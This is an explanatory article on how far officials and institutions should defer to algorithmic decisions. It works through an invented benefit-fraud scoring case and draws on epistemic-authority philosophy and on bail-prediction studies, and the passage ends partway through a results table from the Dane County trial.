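# Normative limits on deference to algorithmic decision-making

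## What deferring to an algorithm means

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into an output; *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests "computer program" as a rough equivalent. Banks use such programs to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will appear for trial, and tax authorities use them to choose which returns to audit. Some of the programs predict better than the officials who use them. The limits of deference concern how far those officials and their institutions ought to follow the output.

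An invented case helps separate the parts of that question. A benefit office pays housing support to people on low incomes and receives 1,000 new claims a week, more than its staff can check. It has bought a model that estimates the probability that each claim is ineligible and flags every claim above 0.7. A caseworker handles the flagged claims. One of them, scored at 0.81, comes from a claimant who cleans offices for two employers. One employer paid a month late, so two wages arrived together and the claimant's income doubled on paper. A minister approved the purchase and answers to parliament for what the office does.

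### Deference, agreement and obedience

To defer is to accept or act on another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the question oneself. An algorithm's "judgement" here means an output that someone can take as an answer, with no implication that the algorithm has a mind. Lawyers have worked on the idea longest, because courts often defer to government agencies. Horwitz (2008), in *Three Faces of Deference*, describes it as replacing one's own judgement with someone else's. Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, builds on that account by describing the person who defers as following a determination they might not have reached independently. Their reason is "content-independent", meaning that it rests on the source of the determination and not on its merits. In Dotan's example, a city council puts a new park where an expert committee recommends,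 although the councillors would have picked another site.

Agreeing with an algorithm is not the same as deferring to it. If a caseworker goes through the payslips, concludes that the claimant earns too much and only then notices the algorithm's flag, the flag did not influence the decision. Dotan complains that many empirical studies count every agency decision that a court leaves standing as a case of deference, even though the judges upheld some of them because they thought the agency was right. The same mistake is easy to make with algorithms, because a caseworker who agrees with 95 flags out of 100 may have deferred in all 95 cases or in none.

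Dotan also distinguishes deference from obedience, because someone who defers always keeps some choice about whether to do so. If the office's rules require the caseworker to stop payment on every flagged claim, a caseworker who complies is obeying the office. The minister deferred to the model earlier, when approving the rule.

Dotan also distinguishes "disagreement deference" from "avoidance deference". In the benefit office, disagreement deference would mean that a caseworker reads the file, thinks the claimant is probably eligible, and stops the payment anyway because the model has a good record. Avoidance deference would mean that a caseworker with forty files and one afternoon stops the payment without opening the file. Only the first caseworker could explain why the model's record outweighed the late wage, because the second does not know that there was a late wage.

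Horwitz identifies legal authority and superior knowledge as two overlapping grounds for deferring to another party. An algorithm holds no office, so any legal authority it has comes from a legislature or agency that adopts it. Without that authority, the only ground for deferring to an algorithm is its record of being right.

### Believing a prediction and acting on it

Deferring to an algorithm about the facts is different from deferring to it about what to do. A person can accept its judgment that a claim is probably ineligible and still decide for themselves whether to stop the payment.

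In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether the output of a reliable system should replace the user's own reasons for believing something (preemption) or count as one strong reason among them (the total evidence view). Neither view determines what the user should do next. The caseworker can fully accept the figure of 0.81 and then stop the payment, keep paying while asking for payslips, telephone the claimant, or let the matter go because the sum is small.

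Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, give the example of bank loans, where the decision depends on the interest rate and the bank's business strategy as well as the probability of repayment. They add that the people who build the prediction often work in a different department or company from the people who decide, and that modelers aim for accuracy while decision-makers pursue the organisation's goals.

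Many systems hide the gap between prediction and action by displaying a recommendation next to the prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions" and points out that many recommendations can fit the same prediction. Someone has to choose the mapping, and that choice is not a finding about the claimant.

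### How a score becomes a decision

The route from records to a stopped payment has six stages: data, target, model, score, threshold and action. The benefit office's data are its past claims, with earnings, addresses, household size and the result of any investigation. The target is what the model learns to predict. The office wants to know who is ineligible, but its records show only whether investigators found a claimant ineligible, so that finding becomes the target. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the decision is about. Police forces also rely on a proxy when they use arrests to measure crime, although many crimes never lead to an arrest.

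Fitting the data to the target produces the model, a formula that turns the details of a new claim into a score. If the model is well calibrated, about 81 in 100 claims with a score of 0.81 are ineligible. The threshold, 0.7, determines which scores trigger the action, here a stop on payment pending review.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points table that Kentucky's courts used from March 2011 to July 2013 to assess the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence before trial. The table had twelve yes-or-no questions and could be worked through by hand. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the category but not the score. A defendant with a new charge while another case was pending (7 points), no verified local address held for at least a year (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of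 drug or alcohol abuse (2) would score 13 and count as a moderate risk. If the same defendant also had no verified means of support (1), the score would be 14 and the category high risk.

Until June 2011 the table came with no advice. Then the state legislature passed a law recommending that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The questions, points and cut-offs stayed the same, so Albright could later use the change to measure how a recommendation affects judges' decisions. A judge who followed the new advice was arguably deferring to the legislature at least as much as to the table.

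Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, give the general form. Let y = 1 stand for the uncertain event (the claim is ineligible) and x for everything the office knows about the claim. The office should act when

P(y = 1 | x) > t*(x)

and otherwise leave the claim alone. Here t*(x) is the threshold that does the most good for people with characteristics x. It can differ from group to group, since stopping the rent money of a family with small children does more damage than stopping a small top-up. In practice, Dominitz and Manski note, users commonly apply one conventional threshold to everybody. Nor does the right threshold have to be anywhere near a half. One American guideline on breast cancer recommends considering preventive drugs when the predicted five-year risk of invasive cancer exceeds 0.0166, so most of the women above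 the line would not develop the disease in that time. Where the line belongs depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and that is a value judgement.

The office has only the model's estimate of the true probability. If no setting of the model's parameters could reproduce the true probabilities, a threshold that would be ideal for a correct model may be a poor one for this model. A minister who buys a model from one supplier and copies a threshold from another office therefore cannot assume that the two will work together.

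### False positives and false negatives

Suppose that 120 of the week's 1,000 claims are in truth ineligible. The model flags 100 claims, and 80 of those are ineligible.

| | Ineligible in truth | Eligible in truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 40 (false negatives) | 860 |

A false positive is an eligible claim that the model flags, and the cleaner with the late wage is one of the twenty. A false negative is an ineligible claim that the model lets through. The model is right about 940 claims in 1,000, but a model that flagged nothing would be right about 880. One in five flagged claimants has done nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the forty missed claims but would also flag more eligible people, and raising it would do the reverse.

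False positives cost claimants their rent money, while false negatives cost taxpayers. Either error can go unnoticed. If an eligible claimant gives up after the payment stops, the office may never record the mistake. Similarly, in McKay's account of bail, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

### Written rules, learned models and language models

What a person defers to depends on how the system was built. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Programmers can turn existing written rules, such as the income limits for a benefit, into software. They can train a model to copy past human decisions, such as the marks teachers gave to essays. Or they can train a model to predict an outcome and base decisions on the prediction, as the benefit office does.

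Deferring to written rules mostly means deferring to the people who wrote them, and to the programmers who filled in whatever the rules left vague. The danger is that the rules are too rigid. The chapter describes an assessor who, filling in a form for an automated system that allocated home care, recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Deferring to a model that copies past decisions means deferring to the judgement of earlier officials, including their bad habits, though the model may look more objective than they did. When a model predicts an outcome instead, people choose which outcome it predicts, but the weight given to each factor comes from the data. Late wages can therefore count as a sign of ineligibility even if nobody ever thought they were one.

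General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit none of these descriptions well. A company trains the model mainly on a large body of text, and the benefit office then writes instructions in ordinary language, asking whether a claim looks eligible. The office has not picked a target or fitted anything to past claims. Unless it asks for a number, there is also no score or threshold to inspect, and the wording of the instructions takes their place.

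The answer also comes with reasons in fluent prose, which makes it harder to tell whether the caseworker agrees with the argument or is deferring to its source. Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, assumes that patients will treat such outputs as reasons, even when trust is misplaced. The answers may also be inconsistent. Lange's earlier paper cites a 2023 finding by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that the order of the options in a multiple-choice question affected language models' answers. Models have improved greatly since then, but an office would still want to know whether the same claim gets the same answer when its documents arrive in a different order.

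### Degrees of human involvement

Albright sets out four arrangements, from the least to the most reliant on algorithms.

| Albright's arrangement | In the benefit office |
|---|---|
| No algorithmic information | The caseworker reads the claim and decides |
| Prediction shown | The caseworker also sees "0.81 probability of ineligibility" |
| Recommendation added | The screen adds "recommended: stop payment" |
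| Rule dictates | Payment stops automatically above 0.7 |

A second set of terms comes from the debate about military robots. Danaher applies them to public decisions in *The Threat of Algocracy* (an algocracy is a governance system in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do). With a human in the loop, the system acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises it or can override it.

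The two vocabularies do not match exactly. Danaher's example of a human on the loop is a tax system that automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants and court summonses, and human agents then choose whether to carry them out. That is close to Albright's third arrangement, which many people would describe as having a human in the loop.

It is also hard to tell from the labels how much the human contributes. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what options the person has, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what liability they carry for the result. A caseworker who has one afternoon to review forty files still counts as being in the loop. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* warns that such a person may "rubber stamp" the output for lack of time, context or skill, or follow it to reduce their own responsibility. Automation bias,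 the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any, makes both more likely. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on its design and implementation, and that riskier processing needs more formal and robust oversight.

### The official and the institution

When a caseworker defers to the model, the decision affects one claim, and the next caseworker may not defer. An office that builds its procedure around the model defers on claims that nobody has made yet, and every claimant with a late wage then gets the same flag. An office that allots forty files to an afternoon has in effect decided that its caseworkers will defer, whatever the staff manual says about independent judgement.

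Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that algorithms should be compared with institutions rather than with individual minds. Organisations rarely leave hiring, lending or admissions to one person's discretion. Because individuals are unreliable, organisations surround these decisions with rules, required reasons and chances to object, and automation tends to displace these safeguards. The common defence that human minds are opaque and biased too overlooks this loss. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price similarly argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine, rather than add a human to it and hope that this is enough.

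An institution can place authority over a benefits claim in three ways. Technocratic decision-making gives authority to whichever person or system decides most accurately, so if a model is better than a caseworker at spotting ineligible claims, its flag determines the outcome. In delegated decision-making, an accountable body gives the algorithm a defined task but keeps responsibility and can take the task back. For example, a minister lets the model sort claims, answers to parliament for the results and can have the model switched off. Distributed decision-making divides authority among several people, institutions and systems that can check one another. In this case, the model flags a claim, a caseworker decides it, and a tribunal can reverse the decision.

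Three safeguards can accompany any of these. An audit systematically examines the system across many cases against a stated standard, and could reveal that one in five flagged claimants is eligible. An appeal lets the claimant have the decision in their own case reconsidered and changed. Participatory specification lets affected people help set what the algorithm aims at, what data it uses and how it weighs errors. For example, claimants with two employers could have warned the office about late wages before it bought the model.

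## When an algorithm's record is a reason to accept its judgement

Suppose a caseworker in the benefit office, working from the file alone, reaches the right answer on 60 of every 100 flagged claims, while the model's flag is right on 80. She opens a flagged file and thinks the claimant is probably eligible. If the track-record argument is sound, she will make worse decisions by giving some weight to both her own view and the flag than by following the flag alone, even though weighing both seems sensible.

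### The track-record argument

A claim is either eligible or ineligible, so whenever the caseworker and the flag disagree, exactly one of them is right. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, she will disagree with about 44 flags in 100, and the flag will be right in 32 of those cases and she in 12. Out of 100 claims, she will get 80 right if she always follows the flag, 60 if she always follows her own reading, and 70 if she sides with the flag in a random half of the disagreements. Departing from the flag improves her accuracy only if she can tell in which disagreements she is right.

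Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, used this kind of reasoning to explain how a government could have authority. On Raz's account, someone has authority over another person if that person would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following instructions from the authority than by working things out alone. The standard example is an arbitrator. Two parties who take a dispute to arbitration and then weigh the ruling against their own views have missed the point of arbitration, because the ruling is meant to replace those views.

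Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* extended the argument from action to belief. On her view, an authority's belief preempts, or replaces, a person's own reasons. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is justified when the person conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to produce beliefs that survive their own reflection than trying to work the matter out themselves. The reason for believing the authority is also content-independent, like the reason for deferring in Dotan's account.

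Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, rejects Zagzebski's extension of Raz's account to belief, arguing that practical and epistemic authority differ too much for Raz's arguments to carry over. One difference is that an arbitrator has to settle what both parties will do, and a ruling that each side only half obeys doesn't do that. Belief comes in degrees, so a caseworker can become a little less sure that a claim is ineligible without upsetting any arrangement.

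### Artificial epistemic authorities

An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone who is much better placed than you to find out the truth in some field and can help you find it. On the usual accounts, the authority also has beliefs and passes them on by testimony, which seems to exclude machines. The philosopher Rico Hauswald wants to count some machines as "artificial epistemic authorities". Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes three options that Hauswald considers: deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition. Hauswald chooses the third, so that deferring to a source means taking facts about it, such as its outputs, as signs of the truth that are strong enough to believe what they indicate.

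Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this counts far too many things as authorities. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so the rings would be an authority on the tree. Zagzebski seems willing to accept such results, since she counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in her basic sense. The result doesn't undermine the track-record argument either. Someone who has guessed a tree's age from its girth is right to drop the guess after counting the rings. Bell's objection counts more against using the word "authority" than against the advice to follow the more reliable source.

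Other critics think that reliability is not enough. Mizrahi argues that language models cannot take responsibility for what they produce and so do not deserve the respect owed to an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high predictive accuracy gives a system genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's outputs can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

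That last condition is stronger than it looks. People believe a thermometer's reading even though the thermometer cannot answer for it, but a manufacturer stands behind the instrument. Likewise, somebody has to stand behind the record of the benefit office's model. "Right on 80 flags in 100" is somebody's assertion, based on a count over some set of past benefit claims and some way of deciding which flags were right. If nobody will vouch for the count, the caseworker has no track record to defer to.

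### Lange's case against preemption

Lange agrees that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities and deserve a great deal of deference. But Lange argues that preemption is still the wrong response to them, because three objections that critics first raised about human experts are stronger when the expert is a machine.

An authority can lack a fact that the person deferring to it knows. That person can usually ask a human expert about it, but a user who has seen a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already accounted for whatever the user has noticed. The caseworker sees that the cleaner's wages arrived late, supposes that a model trained on thousands of claims must account for late wages, and leaves the flag in place.

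The next objection is that people who have learned to trust the wrong authorities cannot correct the mistake if they must set aside their own doubts. Lange thinks AI makes this problem harder to escape, because automated systems can shape what their users see and show no hesitation or self-doubt that might put anyone on guard. The second reason is less convincing. A score of 0.71 expresses doubt more exactly than most human experts do, and chatbots hedge constantly. But a user can rarely tell from a single case whether these signals of doubt are reliable.

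Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises a related worry about human experts who exploit the trust placed in them. Under preemption, a patient who feels that something is wrong with the treatment should set that feeling aside along with their other reasons. Lackey directs the objection at both the original version of preemption and newer, modified ones. A model does not set out to exploit anyone, but a supplier whose fee rises with the number of flags might.

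Lange's remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own reasons. A human expert can usually give them other reasons instead, but a doctor who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis may have no idea which features of the scan mattered. The doctor then understands less, though the diagnoses may be right more often. Accuracy can also suffer later, because a specialist who has stopped reasoning about scans will be slow to notice when the system starts to fail. Lange calls this process expertise atrophy.

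Lange proposes replacing preemption with the total evidence view, under which the user's own reasons still count. As a working rule, the user defers except in four conditions, where they withhold or revisit deference.

| Lange's condition | What it would look like in the benefit office |
|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the field in which anyone has validated the system | The supplier tested the model on employees, and the claimant is self-employed |
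| Undermined reliability: there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors | Most of this week's flags fall on staff of one firm, which has just changed its payday |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees | The tax authority's model, with an equally good record, puts the claimant's income below the limit |
| Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | A letter from the employer explains the late wage |

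These are defeaters, facts that cancel or weaken the reason to defer in a given case. If the caseworker has information that the model lacks, that can count as a defeater. Her own contrary opinion does not, because she is right 60 times in 100 and so is not comparably reliable.

Lange expects few current systems to meet the standard for deference, which includes sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when a defeater is present. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest.

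### A disagreement worked out in odds

How strong does the caseworker's evidence have to be? Odds make this easy to calculate. A flag that is right 80 times in 100 gives odds of 4 to 1 that the claim is ineligible. A caseworker who is right 60 times in 100 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for whatever she thinks. When she thinks the claim is eligible, her odds pull against the flag's, so one divides:

4 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2.67, and 2.67 ÷ 3.67 ≈ 73%

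The flag is still probably right. This is the earlier count of 32 disagreements out of 44 in another form.

Now add the employer's letter. Say that such a letter turns up for 10 of the 20 eligible claimants among the week's 100 flags, and for 2 of the 80 ineligible ones. It is then 20 times as common among the eligible (50% against 2.5%), and so favours eligibility by 20 to 1:

4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, and 0.2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 17%

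Of the twelve flagged claimants with a letter, only two are ineligible, so the caseworker should now go against a flag that she had good reason to follow before she saw the letter. The calculation no longer includes her own odds of 1.5 to 1, because her opinion now rests on the letter and including both would count the letter twice. If she had reached those odds separately, from unrelated parts of the file, she could include them, and the chance that the claimant is ineligible would fall from 17% to 12%.

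Both calculations assume independence, meaning that the caseworker is no more likely to misjudge a claim when the model has misjudged it. That is doubtful, since she and the model use much the same earnings record, and a month of income recorded twice can lead both to the same mistake. Suppose she still gets 60 claims in 100 right but spots only 4 of the 20 wrong flags. She then contradicts 28 flags, of which 24 are right, so when she disagrees the flag is right 86% of the time. Shared mistakes make her disagreement a weaker reason to doubt the flag. At the opposite extreme, she spots all 20 wrong flags but also wrongly clears 40 ineligible claimants. The flag is then right in 40 of 60 disagreements, or 67%, which is the lowest possible figure. With records of 80 and 60, the flag is right in 20 more disagreements per hundred claims than she is, however their errors overlap, so the less reliable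 party's disagreement, without further evidence, never makes the flag more likely to be wrong than right.

The letter is independent of the score if the score does not already reflect it. If the model had read the letter and still put the odds at 4 to 1, dividing by 20 would count the letter twice. Older scoring models use a fixed list of fields, so they usually miss something in the file. If a language model has read every attachment, the caseworker has less to add, and she may have to rely on what the claimant tells her on the telephone.

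Consulting colleagues helps less than one might expect. If each were right 60 times in 100 and their errors were independent, four would all have to disagree with the flag to outweigh it. But the errors of four people reading the same file are far from independent. This is a problem for the philosophers Kempt and Nagel's recommendation that a second physician give an opinion when an AI system contradicts a physician's diagnosis. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) adds that there may be no time for a second opinion in an emergency, and that the second physician may propose yet another treatment.

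### Preemption with exceptions

Under Lange's rule, users should defer whenever none of the four conditions holds. In those cases the user's own opinion makes no difference to the answer, as preemption requires. Defenders of preemption have also been adding exceptions to their view, so it is unclear how much the two views differ.

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, defend a limited version of preemption. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between a piece of evidence and a conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, learning that a red-looking wall is under a red lamp undercuts the visual evidence that the wall is red, but doesn't show that it is some other colour. Constantin and Grundmann think that learning an authority's belief similarly undercuts a layperson's evidence. The layperson then has reason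 to think that someone better placed has already evaluated that evidence, so they think it would be a mistake to keep relying on it directly. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends their argument and concludes that one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

In the case of the letter, the argument supports the caseworker. The model never evaluated the letter, so the flag gives her no reason to think that anyone better placed has dealt with it. A preemptionist can accept Lange's fourth condition without giving up anything important.

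Zagzebski discusses a previously sensible doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, replies that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject an expert's judgement, since some outrageous judgements are true. Grundmann argues that laypeople should not fall back on their own reasoning about the subject, but can use reasons from outside it, such as signs that the doctor is drunk or that other doctors disagree. Grundmann's book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* develops this into a general theory of how laypeople can rationally scrutinise an expert even though the expert's testimony may preempt their own reasoning on the question.

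Lange and a strict preemptionist would still disagree about a caseworker who thinks "this looks like a late wage to me", which is reasoning about the subject. Lange would let her act on the thought if the model plausibly missed the late wage, while the preemptionist would want more than her impression. The preemptionist has a point, because she could misjudge the odds. The figure of 20 to 1 came from a count of letters. If she had only guessed it and the true figure was 3 to 1, the flag would still be right 57% of the time and she would be wrong to go against it. Someone who is right on 60 claims in 100 may be no better at judging how strong the evidence of a letter is. The office can address this by recording how claims with such letters turn out, so that the exception has a track record too. Experiments on overrides can test whether people choose their exceptions well in practice.

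The two views also support different levels of confidence. On a true total evidence view, the probability that a flagged claim is ineligible drops from 80% to 73% when the caseworker disagrees and rises to 86% when she agrees, assuming independence. Under preemption, it stays at 80% either way. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, thinks agreement is an especially awkward case for preemption, because a person who had good reasons for the right answer must discard them. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue formally that preemption is false on reasonable assumptions from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

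If only the number of right answers matters, these shifts in confidence don't change the decision, because 73% is still more than half. But the track-record argument treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and a benefit office shouldn't. Suppose it regards wrongly stopping a payment as three times as bad as wrongly letting one through. It should then stop a payment only when the probability of ineligibility is above 75%, so 73% is not enough. A caseworker who follows every flag wrongly stops twenty payments, which counts as 60 units of harm. One who stops payment only when she agrees with the flag wrongly stops eight payments (24 units) and lets through 32 ineligible claims (32 units), for a total of 56, so she does less harm even though she gets fewer answers right. Even a much less reliable person can therefore improve on the algorithm's decisions, provided that one kind of error is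 worse than the other and that somebody has measured her accuracy as well as the algorithm's.

Lange's definition of the total evidence view supports this kind of weighing, but Lange's rule, read literally, does not, because disagreement from a less reliable person meets none of the four conditions. The rule is close to preemption with exceptions and is probably the safer guide when nobody knows how good the caseworker is.

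### Deferring on moral questions

Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A hypothetical, well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician would rather monitor the patient without medication, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears another bleed. They note that accuracy is a natural measure for a diagnosis but much less so for a treatment recommendation. The scan shows whether there is a clot, but how much bleeding risk to accept in treating it depends partly on what matters to the patient. A system could therefore have a perfect record of detecting clots without any record of judging how much risk is acceptable to a patient.

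The benefit office's threshold of 0.7 is also a value judgement, so it raises the same difficulty. Could an official defer on that too? *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell, 2014) presents a thought experiment about a service that answers moral questions as readily as a map gives directions. Chatbots now offer something like it, with no guarantee that the answers are right.

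Many philosophers find it odd to take a moral view on trust, even from a reliable source. Alison Hills wrote in 2009 that normal adults have strong reasons not to, though she allowed that there are probably exceptions. She thinks a person who does so misses out on moral understanding. Someone who accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may believe something true and still be unable to explain why it is wrong, or to say whether wearing leather is wrong too. Similarly, an official who has only been told that it is unfair to stop a family's rent money before a review may be unable to explain why, or to say whether it is also unfair to a lodger living alone.

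Sarah McGrath narrowed the puzzle to cases where the adviser doesn't know more of the facts. It seems normal for an official to ask how soon tenants face eviction after a missed payment, but stranger for an official who already knows this to ask someone else whether causing the eviction would be wrong. In 2011 McGrath presented this as a problem for moral realists, who think that there are objective moral facts. If there are, deferring to someone who knows them better should be as ordinary as deferring to a chemist about chemistry.

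Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that moral deference seems odd because the other person is usually no better placed to judge than oneself, and deferring to such a person looks suspect on any subject. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that people happily defer on other questions about what one ought to do, such as etiquette, and that moral education seems to depend on children taking some moral views on trust.

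In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) goes further and argues that deference can be a duty, because people ought, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If someone else's moral judgement is more reliable than mine, acting on my own exposes other people to an avoidable risk. They bear that risk while I get the benefit of thinking for myself. An official who evicted a tenant, for example, could hardly justify the decision to the tenant by saying that it was important to reach it unaided.

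Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference and traces it to the emotions. A good person is troubled by the eviction itself, while someone who defers may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right, without seeing what makes it right. This is a real defect in the official, but small compared with the tenant's loss. Howell is more troubled by deference and thinks it may always be second best, but he also allows that the risk of acting wrongly may outweigh this drawback in almost every case.

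Enoch's argument depends on knowing whose moral judgement is more reliable, which is hard to establish for an algorithm. The figure of 80 in 100 comes from investigating past claims to find out who was eligible, but no investigation will show whether catching eighty ineligible claims justifies twenty wrong stops. One can test a chatbot on moral questions whose answers nearly everyone accepts, but a good score there may not carry over to the disputed questions on which an official would want advice. Scoring it against a panel's opinions measures how well it predicts the panel, and if an official scores it against her own opinions, she measures only how far it agrees with her.

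Other evidence can partly substitute for an answer key. People sometimes regret a series of decisions and notice that a colleague objected to each one, which is evidence that the colleague sees something they miss. People can also have reason to distrust their own judgement. A manager whose budget grows with every stopped payment is badly placed to judge whether the threshold is fair, and might do better to accept almost any disinterested person's view. Neither kind of evidence gives odds of 4 to 1, or anything precise enough to justify setting one's own moral reasons aside altogether.

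An official can also ask the chatbot for its argument. If she follows the argument, looks for what it leaves out and is persuaded, she is agreeing rather than deferring, and she has the understanding that Hills wanted her to have. She still needs enough moral judgement to recognise a bad argument when it is well written.

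## How algorithms and human decision-makers are compared

The caseworker's 60 right answers in 100 and the model's 80 are invented figures. To get real ones, researchers have to give a person and an algorithm the same cases, find out the right answer to each, and count the mistakes. Finding out the right answer is the hardest step, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns it.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

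The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl distinguished collecting information about a person from combining it into a forecast. In clinical prediction, a professional combines the information in their head. In statistical prediction, which later writers also call mechanical, a formula or table combines it, so the same inputs always produce the same forecast. The inputs can include a clinician's impressions if the clinician records them as ratings. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and breaches of parole. In nearly all of them, the statistical method did at least as well.

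Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight is no use if he has just broken his leg. The employer's letter about the late wage is the same kind of fact.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions about health and behaviour with predictions made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 63 of the studies, the professionals did substantially better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 65. Experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

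In almost half the studies, an institution that replaced its professionals with the formula would have gained little or no accuracy, though it might have saved money. Yet people often cite this research as if formulas were always far more accurate. Where formulas are more accurate, it is probably in large part because they are consistent. The economist Mullainathan notes that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, which a formula cannot do.

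*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) accepts the findings of Meehl and Grove but points out that the available data often lack outcomes for some cases, such as those of detained defendants. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem because the "label" is the true outcome and earlier human decisions determined which cases have one.

### The New York bail study

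Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to get around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018). They used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released nearly three-quarters of them before trial. The researchers trained a model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that judges were then supposed to consider under New York law.

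They got around the missing outcomes by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. A stricter judge with a similar caseload releases 80, and 15 miss court. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten it ranks as riskiest to jail. Their outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them. If six of the ten missed court, only 12 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would then have jailed as many people as the stricter judge, with 12 defendants missing court instead of 15, and nobody would have had to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

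This method can test the algorithm's choice of extra people to jail, but not its choice of whom to release among those even the lenient judge jailed. For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, following the algorithm could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

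The assumption could be wrong, because judges see things that aren't in the file, such as whether a defendant's family has come to court, and the people they jail may be riskier than they look on paper. But the comparison between lenient and strict judges doesn't depend on the assumption, and it also favoured the algorithm. So did the judges' decisions about the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest. They released almost half of them, and more than half of those released then missed court.

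Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal. If a defendant's courtroom manner sways a judge but doesn't predict whether the defendant will return to court, the judge would do better to ignore it. The finding weakens the case for trusting what judges see outside the file, though it doesn't show that all of it is worthless.

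### The Dane County trial

The New York estimates describe what would have happened if judges had followed an algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a research team that included James Greiner and Kosuke Imai ran a trial that gave judges a real tool in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with some local policy settings to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit to go free, or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

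In about half the cases, the judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation. In the rest, the judge decided without them, and the researchers recorded what the tool would have recommended.

| Cases decided without the tool | Tool would recommend signature bond | Tool would recommend cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

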